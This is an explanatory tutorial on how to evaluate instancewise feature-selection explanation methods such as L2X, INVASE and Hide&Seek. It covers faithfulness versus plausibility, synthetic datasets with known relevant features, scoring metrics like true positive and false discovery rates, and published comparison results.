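# How to evaluate instancewise feature-selection explanations with metrics, synthetic data and human judgement

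## What an instancewise feature selection is and what it claims

Instancewise feature selection explains a machine-learning model's output on a single input. It picks a small subset of the input's features, such as ten words of a text or four patches of an image, and presents that subset as the basis for the output. Chen, Song and colleagues proposed the approach in *Learning to Explain* (2018), along with a method called L2X, which they tested on artificial data, real data and people. Other researchers have since found faults in L2X and in the ways of testing it, most recently in 2026.

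One of the film reviews in the L2X paper calls its film "unrealistic, boring and way too long". The reviewer got tired of the lead character's struggles and wishes they had skipped the film. A sentiment classifier, here a neural network that sorts reviews into positive and negative, correctly labels the review negative. Suppose an explanation method then highlights ten words: *sorry, unrealistic, boring, way, too, long, tired, arduous, wish, skipped*. The highlight is a claim about the network, and a reader's agreement with it shows only that those words would convince a reader. The network may have relied on the actress's name instead, if the reviews in its training data were mostly negative about her films. What would make the highlight a true explanation?

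### Features, selections and scores

The input is a list of d features, x = (x1, …, xd). In the review, each word is a feature. A selection S is the set of positions that the method picks, x_S is the values at those positions, and the mask has a 1 at each picked position and a 0 everywhere else. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example in which the input is (a, b, c), the mask is (0, 1, 1), and the explanation consists of the mask plus the values b and c. The explanation includes the mask because a value means little without its position. For example, a healthy patient can have a heart rate above 110, but a body temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal.

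Many of the methods use two neural networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector takes the full input and chooses the features. The predictor receives only the chosen features, usually with zeros in place of the others, and predicts the output from them. The predictor is separate from the model being explained, so the film example involves three networks: the classifier, the selector and the predictor.

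Older feature selection is global, producing one list of useful features for a whole dataset. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) illustrates the limits of this with a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warmer days. A global list would name every drink. An instancewise selection for a cold day should leave out the iced drinks. It should also include the temperature, a "switch feature" that matters every day because it determines which drinks affect profit.

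A selection also differs from a vector of importance scores, which most explanation methods return. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe such a vector as distributing credit or blame for a prediction among the features. Evaluators turn scores into a selection by ranking the features and keeping the k highest, which can lose information about evidence against the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, show a diagnosis of flu in which sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it. If the features are ranked by absolute score and k = 3, all three features are selected, but the selection doesn't show which one counts against the diagnosis. Ranking by signed score with k = 2 leaves out the absence of fatigue altogether.

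### The formal aim and L2X's version of it

Ellinson and colleagues state the aim as finding the smallest S that satisfies

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x).

Someone who knew only the selected values would then give each label the same probability as someone who knew the whole input. The full input always satisfies this equality, so the result is an explanation only because S must also be as small as possible. Exact equality is rare in practice, so practical methods approximate it. Reviews in IMDB, the collection behind the film example, average 231 words, and it would be surprising if ten of those words carried exactly the same information about the label as the whole review.

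L2X instead fixes the size of the selection. The user sets the number of features, k, and L2X trains a selector to maximise the mutual information I(X_S; Y) between the selected features and the model's label Y. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a label is 1 when two fair coins differ. Knowing one coin leaves the label a fifty-fifty guess, so the mutual information is zero. Knowing both coins determines the label, so the mutual information is one bit. L2X's objective scores the selected features as a set, so it captures the coins' joint relevance, which scoring each coin separately would miss.

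Chen and colleagues proved that, for each input, the ideal selector picks the S with the lowest expected value of log 1/p(Y | x_S), where Y follows the model's own probabilities on the full input. If the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 90% on the full review, a selection that makes "negative" 85% likely scores 0.9 × ln(1/0.85) + 0.1 × ln(1/0.15), or about 0.336, and a vaguer selection at 60% scores 0.551. A selection at 99% scores 0.470, which is worse than the one at 85% even though it favors the right label more strongly. The lowest possible score, 0.325, comes at exactly 90%, where the equality in the formal aim holds. So a selection scores best when it matches the model's confidence, and one made up only of the most strongly negative words can score worse because it makes "negative" too likely.

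Checking every subset to find this optimum is infeasible. Chen and colleagues cut or padded each review to 400 words, which leaves about 2.6 × 10^19 ways to choose ten. L2X instead trains a selector and a predictor together. The selector gives every word a weight. L2X then makes ten noisy draws from those weights, each of which puts nearly all its mass on one word, and takes the largest value at each position across the draws to form an almost binary mask. This is the Gumbel-softmax trick, which keeps the calculation smooth enough for gradient methods to adjust both networks. The mask multiplies the embeddings, the vectors that represent the words, and the predictor estimates the classifier's output from the result. Training raises the log-probability that the predictor gives to the classifier's label. Up to a constant, this log-probability is a lower bound on the mutual information, and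 the bound is exact when the predictor has learned the true p(y | x_S). After training, L2X drops the noise and returns the ten words with the largest weights as the explanation.

The methods that researchers most often score alongside L2X differ in what they compute:

- LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, removes parts of the input at random, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear model with at most K features to them.
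- SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, gives each feature its Shapley value: the average change in the expected output when that feature becomes known, over all orders in which the features could become known.
- Saliency maps, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), score each pixel by how strongly the output for a class responds to a tiny change in it.
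- INVASE, by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, trains a selector and a predictor with a reinforcement-learning technique and lets the size of the selection vary between inputs.
- REAL-X, by Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trains the predictor first, on randomly masked inputs, and only then the selector.
- Hide&Seek trains both networks together but replaces a proportion of each feature with random draws from that feature's distribution, where L2X puts zeros.

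These methods do not agree with one another. Sarpong and Commey report a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Explaining the data and explaining the model

S explains the data when the y in the formal aim is the label recorded in the dataset, and the model when y is the classifier's output. In the first case, S contains the words that go with negative reviews. Jethani and colleagues allow both readings in their definition, and papers often don't keep them separate.

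The L2X classifier was right on 90% of the 25,000 test reviews, so its label differs from the true label on roughly 2,500 of them. One of these reviews calls Bollywood a "parasite" and the film a "rookie mistake", but the classifier marked it positive. A selection containing *parasite* and *mistake* is an excellent explanation of the true label, but almost certainly a wrong explanation of the classifier's output. Other words in the review, such as *classic* and *oscar*, are more likely to explain that output.

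The two targets can differ even where the labels agree. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model of five-year mortality on survey data from 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). They computed Shapley values in two ways. The interventional method fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones, and it gave BMI no credit. The observational method fills them in according to their correlations with the known features, and it gave BMI credit although the model never used it.

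To see the mechanism in a smaller case, suppose the model's output is x1 alone. Let x1 and x2 be jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and let both equal 1 for the person in question. The interventional values are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Under the observational rule, learning x2 first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, and learning it after x1 adds nothing. The value of x2 is the average over the two orders, 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for x1. A selection with k = 2 would include x2, which has no effect on the model's output.

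Whether interventional or observational values are better depends on what the user needs. For rejected loan applicants, Chen, Janizek and colleagues found that changing the features ranked highest by interventional values lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than using the observational ranking. For biologists looking for the genes behind a drug response, they simulated a response from 40 of 1,000 genes and found that the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) doesn't offer this choice. It estimates importance from the data and the predictions without querying the model, so it can only aim to explain the data.

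The formal aim for selections is observational, so a selection can meet it without naming the features the model uses. Suppose a table holds the same measurement in two columns and the model uses only one of them. Either column gives the same p(y | x_S) and the same mutual information, so a selector that names the unused column satisfies the definition, even if the labels come from the model.

It also affects tests on artificial data. Chen, Song and colleagues trained networks on data whose relevant features they knew, and assumed from the low error rate that the networks had captured those features and ignored the noise. *AttributionLab* (2023) disputes this inference, because a model can reach 100% accuracy on a dataset by learning some other association and ignoring features that determine the labels. An explanation that correctly names the features such a model uses would then get a lower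 score.

"The data" also means a particular collection. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out texts. LIME attributed one prediction to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The selection was a fair account of the classifier and that collection, although the words have nothing to do with religion.

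### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. Most people shown "Posting" as a sign of atheism would call it a bad explanation, but that verdict considers only plausibility. As far as anyone can tell, the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. A judge who sees one alongside a prediction of reoffending will believe that the model weighed proper reasons, and may act on that belief.

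Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be part of a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human annotations of the "right" words are unsuitable too, because they mark what a model should use, and a method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. Better human performance with the explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would reflect nothing about how the model works.

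Recent experiments support the distinction between plausibility and fidelity. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training objectives meant to make image models use the right evidence. Objectives that made the explanations more plausible did not improve measured fidelity as consistently, and an objective that made the models more robust to misleading shortcuts could lower measured fidelity.

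Faithfulness is hard to measure because a model's decision process can't be observed directly. Evaluators therefore rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail somewhere, because it simplifies, and argue for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, so it needs a definite claim to measure against. Ten highlighted words could mean that these words are enough to produce the label, or that the label would change without them. In a review with thirty damning words, almost any ten may be enough to produce the label, but removing any ten may leave it unchanged.

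### Three kinds of test

Evaluators can draw on known answers, on the model's responses and on people's responses, and the L2X paper used all of them.

With synthetic data, the evaluator writes the rule that generates the labels, so they know which features are relevant and can check whether a selection contains them. This is the most direct test of an explanation of the data. It is seldom possible with real datasets because, as *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) observes, we rarely know which features generate each label, and we cannot find out by deleting features and seeing how a prediction changes.

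Deletion gives evidence about the model because the evaluator alters the input according to the selection and records how the output changes. Chen, Song and colleagues measured post-hoc accuracy, which is how often the classifier gives the same label to the ten selected words alone as to the full review. Such tests suit the claim that the selected words are enough, though a selector can also score well by encoding, which means that its choice of words gives away the label.

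For the human test, Chen, Song and colleagues showed the ten words to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, asked them for the sentiment of the review, and compared their answers with the classifier's label. They stated their assumption that the key words convey an attitude to the film that a person can recognise. Where this assumption fails, faithful explanations score badly. For example, if a classifier relies on "Posting", "Host" and "Re" to predict "atheism", an explanation that correctly selects those words will fail the test because nobody could guess the label from them.

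## Making test data in which the relevant features are known

The recipe for a test on synthetic data has five steps:

1. Draw the features at random, including some that the rule will ignore.
2. Write a rule that turns the other features into a label, or into the probability of a label.
3. For each instance, record which features the rule used.
4. Train the model on the features and labels, without the record.
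5. Explain the model's output on new instances and compare the selections with the record.

An evaluator who wants to test explanations of the data can skip the fourth step, because a selector can learn from the labels directly.

Moustafa's *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* applies the recipe on a large scale. Each dataset has 10,000 instances and 48 features. Moustafa divides the instances into groups, gives each group one of twelve rules, and stores the rule and its features for every instance. One rule uses a single feature, and another compares the sum of ten squared features with a threshold. This design needs a feature that reveals the group. Otherwise the input doesn't show which rule applies, and no selection of features can fully explain the label. Any such feature should also be stored as relevant.

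### L2X's four datasets

For their first three datasets, Chen and colleagues drew ten independent features from a standard normal distribution. They made the probability of label 1 proportional to e^U, where U depends on the dataset. If label 0 has a weight of 1, then P(Y = 1 | X) = e^U / (1 + e^U).

- **XOR:** U = X1X2.
- **Orange skin:** U = X1² + X2² + X3² + X4² − 4.
- **Nonlinear additive:** U = −100 sin(2X1) + 2 abs(X2) + X3 + exp(−X4).
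- **Switch:** X1 comes from one of two normal distributions, centred at 3 and −3, with equal probability. One of them goes with the orange-skin rule on X2 to X5, and the other with the additive rule on X6 to X9.

XOR stands for "exclusive or". The dataset works like the earlier example with two coins, with plus and minus signs in place of heads and tails. Suppose X1 = 2. If X2 = 1, then U = 2 and the probability of label 1 is 0.881. If X2 = −1, then U = −2 and the probability is 0.119. These two values of X2 are equally likely, and the two probabilities average 0.5. The probabilities for any other value of X2 and its negative also average 0.5, because the probabilities for U and −U always add up to 1. Someone who knows only that X1 = 2 therefore can't predict the label better than a coin toss, and the same holds for any other value of X1 or X2 alone.

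Anyone who rebuilds these datasets should check the signs, because software that converts PDFs to text often drops minus signs. In the orange-skin rule, this leaves a gap before the 4. Reading the gap as a plus sign makes U at least 4, which gives every instance at least a 98% probability of label 1. With the correct sign, about 44% of the labels are 1, so you can catch the mistake by counting labels. Losing the minus sign in exp(−X4) is harmless, since X4 and −X4 have the same distribution.

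More seriously, the paper's description of the switch data contradicts itself. Chen and colleagues first assign X2 to X5 to the distribution centred at 3, but then list features 1 to 5 as the true ones for the distribution centred at −3. If an evaluator generated the data by one version and recorded the relevant features by the other, a perfect selection would match only one of the five recorded features, X1. An evaluator can resolve the contradiction using *l2x synthetic*, a small Python package on PyPI that contains the generators for all four datasets, by checking which features the labels depend on when the switch is near 3.

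### Syn1 to Syn6

Yoon and colleagues tested INVASE on six related datasets, which later papers adopted. Each dataset has eleven independent standard normal features, and P(Y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^U). This swaps the two labels compared with L2X but doesn't affect which features are relevant. The formulas below are those used by Ellinson and colleagues.

| Dataset | U | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|
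| Syn1 | x1x2 | x1, x2 |
| Syn2 | x3² + x4² + x5² + x6² − 4 | x3 to x6 |
| Syn3 | −10 sin(0.2x7) + abs(x8) + x9 + exp(−x10) − 2.4 | x7 to x10 |
| Syn4 | Syn1 if x11 < 0, otherwise Syn2 | x11, plus x1 and x2 or x3 to x6 |
| Syn5 | Syn1 if x11 < 0, otherwise Syn3 | x11, plus x1 and x2 or x7 to x10 |
| Syn6 | Syn2 if x11 < 0, otherwise Syn3 | x11, plus x3 to x6 or x7 to x10 |

A harder version adds 89 noise features, for a total of 100.

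The switch feature x11 belongs in the relevant set even though it never enters the formula for U. In a Syn4 instance with x11 = −1, x1 = 2, x2 = 1, and x3 to x6 all equal to 0, Syn1 applies because x11 is negative, so U is 2 and the probability of label 1 is 0.119. If x11 is hidden and the other six values are revealed, Syn1 and Syn2 are equally likely to apply. Syn1 would give 0.119 and Syn2 would give 0.982, so the best estimate is 0.55. The selection {x1, x2, x11} gives the correct probability, and no selection without x11 can do so. Some methods still omit the switch, for reasons related to encoding.

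Published versions of these formulas differ. *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (Peng, Fang and Li, 2023) defines Syn2 with x1, x2 and x3 instead of x3 to x6, although its Syn4 has the usual features. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) defines the probability as 1 / (1 + g) and gives g as an exponential for the first two rules but not for the third. The third rule can therefore produce an invalid probability. If x7 = π/4 and x8, x9 and x10 are all 0, g is −9 and the probability is −0.125.

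The additive rule varies most. Ellinson and colleagues found that its formula in both the L2X paper and the INVASE paper differs from the one in the accompanying code. They call the discrepancy minor and follow the INVASE code. But the constants determine how much each feature matters. For independent normal features, it is possible to calculate how much of the variance of U comes from the sine term:

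| Version | U | Share from the sine term |
|---|---|---|
| L2X paper | −100 sin(2x) + 2 abs(x′) + x″ + exp(−x‴) | 99.9% |
| L2X code | −100 sin(0.2x) + abs(x′) + x″ + exp(−x‴) − 2.4 | 98.5% |
| INVASE paper | −10 sin(2x) + 2 abs(x′) + x″ + exp(−x‴) | 87.5% |
| INVASE code | −10 sin(0.2x) + abs(x′) + x″ + exp(−x‴) − 2.4 | 38.9% |

All four versions nominally have four relevant features, but in both L2X versions three of these features hardly affect the label. A study that reports results on "the additive dataset" should therefore print the formula from the code used to produce those results.

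Even with the right formula, the record of which features are relevant is partly a convention. In XOR, suppose X1 = 0.01. The label is then close to a coin toss whatever X2 is, so X1 alone is almost a complete explanation, but the record lists both features. Oosterhuis and colleagues built a dataset of ten binary features in which some instances have two equally good explanations. They multiply the features in pairs, add the five products and square the sum. If x1 = 0, the product x1x2 is 0 and x2 is irrelevant. If both are 0, either one alone is enough to show that the product is 0. The evaluator then has to accept either feature or leave such instances out.

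### Did the model learn the rule?

L2X's test on these datasets assumes that a network with a low error rate has learned the rule, an assumption that AttributionLab disputes. In its catalogue of explanation metrics, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) describes a similar assumption as central to this kind of evaluation.

A low error rate is hard to recognize when the labels are random draws. In XOR, a model that had learned the rule perfectly would still get 36.8% of the labels wrong, and one that guessed would get 50% wrong, so an error rate of 40% is close to the best possible. Chen and colleagues don't report the error rates of their networks.

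Trained models can also fall well short of what is possible. Oosterhuis and colleagues trained one predictor on all eleven features and another on only the features that the rule used for each instance. They measured each predictor's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random instance with label 1 above a random instance with label 0. Guessing gives 0.5. On Syn1, the predictor with all the features reached 0.578 and the one with only the relevant features reached 0.700. On Syn4, the figures were 0.558 and 0.818. Even with 10,000 training instances, the predictor with all the features barely beat guessing on Syn4. A faithful explanation of such a model could easily disagree with the recorded relevant features.

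A model can also get an excellent error rate while ignoring relevant features. With the additive formula in the L2X paper, a model that used only X1 could name the more likely label for over 99% of instances. With the constants in the L2X code, it could still do so for at least 95%. The error rate is therefore very weak evidence of whether a network learned to use X2, X3 and X4.

Correlated features cause the opposite problem, where the model uses a feature that the rule ignores. Suppose the target is x1, and x2 is a noise feature whose correlation with x1 is 0.9. A linear model trained with a mild penalty (0.1 times the sum of its squared weights) gives x1 a weight of 0.725 and x2 a weight of 0.225, and still accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the target. An explanation that names x2 describes this model correctly but not the rule. If the two columns are identical, the error rate can't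 show which one a model uses.

There are better checks than the error rate:

- **Compare probabilities.** The evaluator knows the true probability of each label and can compare it with the model's output on new instances. In switch data, this should be done separately for each branch, since a model may learn the easier rule and fail on the other.
- **Intervene on one feature at a time.** The evaluator replaces a feature with a new random draw and keeps the rest. If the feature is noise, the output should not change. In the linear example, raising x2 by one unit changes the output by 0.225, which exposes the problem at once. With independent features, the altered instance is as ordinary as the original.
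- **Score only some predictions.** DFKI passes on a recommendation to evaluate explanations only where the model is both correct and confident. This helps less when labels are noisy. In XOR, a pure guess is right half the time, so one correct prediction is weak evidence that the model used the rule.

The evaluator can also skip training and use the rule itself as the model, which leaves no doubt about which features the model uses. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, point out that this restricts the test to methods that need only inputs and outputs. For methods that need access to a network's internals, the evaluator can set the weights by hand, as AttributionLab does. For example, a network needs only two hidden units to output 1 when two coins differ. One unit computes max(0, x1 − x2), the other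 computes max(0, x2 − x1), and the output is their sum. Every other feature has a weight of zero, so it cannot affect the output.

### Correlated features and real tables

Real data rarely has independent normal features, and adding correlations is an easy way to make synthetic data more realistic. Ellinson and colleagues gave every pair of features in Syn1 to Syn6 the same correlation and varied it from 0 to 0.9. Peng and colleagues used 100 features and set the correlation between features i and j to (1/2)^|i−j|, so it falls from 0.5 between neighbours to almost zero between features ten places apart.

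The labels still depend only on the features in the rule, but other features now carry some of the same information. When all correlations are 0.9, each noise feature has the same sign as the switch 86% of the time. In Peng and colleagues' data, the noise feature x12 has the same sign as x11 two-thirds of the time. A selector that picks x12 is wrong according to the record, but x12 still helps to predict the label.

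Correlation between features also changes what a dataset tests. In L2X's version of XOR, the features are independent, so knowing only that X1 = 2 leaves the probability of label 1 at 0.5. If X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, X2 is probably close to 1.8, and the probability of label 1 rises to about 0.96. The dataset then no longer tests whether a method can find features that are informative only together, even though the rule for generating labels is the same.

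For more realism, an evaluator can take the features from real records and invent only the labels. Ellinson and colleagues did this with data on 30,000 credit card holders. They applied the formulas for Syn1 to Syn6 to a set of highly correlated columns, including bills and payments from consecutive months, and used age as the switch. The features keep the distributions and correlations of real financial data, which no simple simulation would reproduce, and the evaluator still knows the exact rule behind the labels. However, one month's bill may predict the label nearly as well as the next month's, so it is harder to say that a selector was wrong to choose the one that isn't in the rule. The rule is also artificial, so success shows that a method can handle real financial features, but it doesn't show that the method would find the features behind real defaults.

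The same authors built a similar test from 1990 California census data, using longitude to divide the state into three regions. In the west, the label depends on the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms; in the middle, on population and household size; and in the east, on income and the age of the houses. The relevant features for each record are therefore longitude and two others. A real process of this kind is easier to imagine than one based on the product of two bills, although the formulas are just as arbitrary.

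### Shortcuts planted in real text

An evaluator can plant a relevant feature in film reviews, even though they have no columns to put into a formula. DFKI lists inserting a trigger into some inputs, so that it decides the model's prediction, as a common strategy. For example, an evaluator might add a made-up word to some of the negative training reviews and label those reviews positive. A model trained on this data can learn to predict "positive" whenever the word appears, whatever else the review says.

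After planting a made-up word in positive training reviews, the evaluator still has to check that the model learned to use it. Suppose the evaluator adds the word to 1,000 new reviews that the model had classified as negative, and the model now classifies 940 of them as positive. In those 940, the word changed the prediction, so a good explanation of the new prediction should include it. The evaluator should leave the other 60 out of the test. A second made-up word, with no link to either label, serves as a control. If it also changes many predictions, the model is reacting to strange words in general. The evaluator should also vary the position of the planted word, or the model may learn that something odd at the start of a review means "positive".

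This design keeps the vocabulary, grammar and length of real reviews, and it tests the model's actual behavior. But the evaluator knows the relevance of only one word. If L2X selects ten words, including the planted one, the evaluator can't tell which of the other nine the model also used, if any. Reviews that were already positive are even less informative, since the model could have reached the same label without the planted word.

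### Ground truth from interventions on the model

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues get their ground truth from the model instead of the labelling rule. They build on FunnyBirds, an earlier dataset of computer-generated birds in 50 classes. The combination of parts, such as beak, wings and tail, determines a bird's class. To measure how much a part matters, they remove it, fill the space with the background that it had covered, and record the change in the model's output:

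g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j).

If removing the beak lowers the score for the correct class from 0.9 to 0.3, the beak's importance is 0.6. The training images include birds with missing parts, which avoids a common problem with deletion tests on ordinary photographs, where the edited images are unlike those the model was trained on.

They extend the idea to three other kinds of data:

- **Black-and-white images** show only the silhouettes of the birds. Some classes differed only in color, so the number of classes drops from 50 to 47.
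- **Time series** come from the outlines of the silhouettes. Each value is the distance from a point on the outline to the bird's centre, and a series has up to 1,251 values. To intervene, the authors remove a part from the image and trace the outline again.
- **Tables** have three features, each with 101 possible values between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if 0.5 sin(πx1/2) + 0.25 sin(πx2/2) + 0.125 sin(πx3/2) is greater than 0.6. An intervention lowers one feature by a single step of 0.01, so the result is always a valid input.

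The models had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.89 on the images, 0.63 on the time series and 0.98 on the tables. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that the lower scores do not undermine the test, because the interventions measure what the model does, whether or not its predictions are correct. This is an advantage over L2X's assumption, but it also means the results provide little evidence about whether an explanation would find the features that determine the true label.

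The interventions can also miss relevant features. In the table with all three features equal to 1, the sum is 0.875, well above the threshold, and lowering x1 by one step barely changes it. A model that had learned the rule would give almost the same output, so x1 would get an importance near zero. But if x1 were 0, the sum would be 0.375 and the label would change. Removing whole parts can miss relevant features too, as with the review full of damning words. If either the beak or the tail alone is enough to identify a bird, both get an importance of zero.

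The choice of intervention can also favor some methods. Many explanation methods estimate importance by altering part of the input and measuring the change in output, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define their ground truth in the same way. A method that used the same intervention would automatically get a perfect score. To test a selector such as L2X, the evaluator would also have to choose a cutoff that turns the importance scores into a set of relevant features.

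XAI-Units is a benchmark that pairs datasets with models whose mechanisms are known, so the evaluator doesn't have to infer from error rates or interventions which features a model uses. If an explanation method fails, the failure is easy to interpret because neither the data nor the training can be to blame. These tests are somewhat less realistic, however, and a method that correctly explains a small model with a simple mechanism may still fail on a large network trained on film reviews.

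## Scoring selections against the known features

Once the evaluator has a record of the relevant features, scoring a selection is mostly counting. Take a Syn4 instance with x11 = −1, whose relevant features are x1, x2 and x11. Suppose a method ranks all eleven features, starting with x2, x7, x1, x5, x9 and x11, and selects the top five. Evaluators commonly use five metrics:

- **Median rank** is the median position of the relevant features in the ranking. Here they hold positions 1, 3 and 6, so the median rank is 3. The best possible value is 2. With four relevant features, the best value is 2.5, the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4.
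- **True positive rate (TPR)** is the share of relevant features that the method selected. It found x1 and x2 but missed x11, so the TPR is 2/3, or 67%.
- **False discovery rate (FDR)** is the share of selected features that are irrelevant. Three of the five are, so the FDR is 60%.
- **F1** combines the TPR with precision, which is 1 − FDR. The formula is 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR), which gives 50%.
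- **Switch-feature selection rate** is the share of instances in which the method selected the switch feature. This instance counts as a miss.

A score for a whole dataset depends on whether you average the scores of individual instances or pool the counts first. If a method finds all three relevant features in one instance and none of five in another, the average TPR is 50%, but the pooled TPR is 3/8, or 37.5%. Ellinson and colleagues score each instance, average over the dataset, and report the median of 20 runs. In one of their results, INVASE has a TPR of 58% and an FDR of 31%. Those two numbers give an F1 of 63%, but the published F1 is 57% because they calculated F1 for each instance before averaging.

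Empty selections need a separate rule because their FDR is zero divided by zero. Sun and Wang (2022) note in *Toward Causal-Aware RL* that INVASE selects nothing when the penalty on the number of features is large. If the evaluator counts the FDR of an empty selection as 0%, a method that never selects anything gets a perfect FDR. Its TPR would be 0%, so evaluators should always report FDR and TPR together.

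### L2X's results by median rank

In 2018, Chen and colleagues used median rank to compare L2X with LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and two other methods that use the network's internals, DeepLIFT and Taylor. They used 10,000 validation instances from each of their four datasets. DeepLIFT traces the difference between the output and a reference output back to the features. The method they call Taylor multiplies each feature by the gradient of the output.

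L2X beat every other method on the nonlinear additive and switch datasets. L2X, DeepLIFT and SHAP performed best on XOR. All the methods came close to the optimum on orange skin, where the results of L2X and LIME varied least between instances. Chen and colleagues present these results as box plots, without a table of scores.

This was a strong result, but median rank can be good even when a relevant feature is ranked last. In the example above, x11 could drop from sixth place to last and the median rank would still be 3. The switch dataset has ten features, five of them relevant, so the best possible median rank is also 3. A method would achieve this in every instance if it ranked the switch feature last and the other four relevant features first, since the ranks would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. L2X's win on the switch data therefore doesn't show that it ranked the switch feature highly.

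### The Hide&Seek comparison

Ellinson and colleagues compared eight methods on Syn1 to Syn6, with 10,000 instances for training and 10,000 for testing. Two of the methods are global, namely random forest, which averages many decision trees, and LASSO, a linear model with a penalty that pushes weights to zero. Hide&Seek, INVASE and REAL-X choose how many features to select. For the other methods, Ellinson and colleagues fixed this number, k, at 2 for Syn1, 4 for Syn2 and Syn3, and 5 for Syn4 to Syn6.

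Each cell below gives the TPR and then the FDR, in percent. The last three rows are calculated reference points for methods with a fixed k.

| Method | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 | 99 / 4 | 97 / 3 | 98 / 4 |
| INVASE | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 90 / 4 | 83 / 1 | 90 / 9 |
| REAL-X | 100 / 9 | 100 / 4 | 82 / 1 | 98 / 15 | 88 / 9 | 91 / 4 |
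| SHAP | 64 / 36 | 95 / 5 | 92 / 8 | 72 / 38 | 74 / 38 | 72 / 28 |
| LIME | 19 / 81 | 100 / 0 | 96 / 4 | 54 / 51 | 50 / 54 | 51 / 49 |
| L2X | 30 / 70 | 75 / 25 | 43 / 57 | 44 / 65 | 53 / 57 | 53 / 47 |
| Random forest | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 67 / 40 | 67 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| LASSO | 0 / 100 | 50 / 50 | 75 / 25 | 58 / 55 | 56 / 50 | 60 / 40 |
| *Random choice* | 18 / 82 | 36 / 64 | 36 / 64 | 45 / 64 | 45 / 64 | 45 / 55 |
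| *Best single list* | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 80 / 40 | 80 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| *Perfect ranking* | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 20 | 100 / 20 | 100 / 0 |

Hide&Seek has the highest TPR on all three datasets with a switch. INVASE matches its FDR on Syn4 and has a lower FDR on Syn5. SHAP explained an ensemble of decision trees and LIME explained a neural network, so part of the gap between their scores may come from the difference in models.

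When k equals the number of relevant features, the TPR and FDR must add up to 100%, because an irrelevant feature is selected for each relevant one missed. Checking this sum is a quick way to catch misprints. Peng and colleagues reprint scores from the INVASE paper for a version of Syn1 with 100 features, where SHAP has a TPR of 4.4% and an FDR of 85.6%. If SHAP selected two features, as the other scores suggest, the FDR should be 95.6%.

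### What chance gives

Suppose a method picks k of d features at random, and r of the d are relevant. Each relevant feature has a k/d chance of selection, so the expected TPR is k/d. Each selected feature has an r/d chance of being relevant, so the expected FDR is 1 − r/d, whatever k is.

Picking five of the eleven features at random gives an expected TPR of 5/11, or 45%. In Syn4, half the instances have three relevant features and half have five, so the expected FDR is 73% for the former and 55% for the latter, or 64% on average. This matches the FDR that Oosterhuis and colleagues report on Syn4 for a baseline that selects every feature.

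L2X's scores on Syn4, a TPR of 44% and an FDR of 65%, are therefore what random picks would give. When Ellinson and colleagues ran L2X with smaller selections, its TPR was 36% with k = 4 and 27% with k = 3, and its FDR stayed at 65%. These scores also match chance after rounding. With 89 noise features added, L2X's F1 was between 2% and 5% on five of the six datasets. Random picks would give the same values if k is unchanged.

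A selector can score at chance level without picking at random. L2X selected the switch feature in about 58% of instances, somewhat above the 45% expected by chance, so on Syn4 it must have picked the other relevant features less often than a random selector would.

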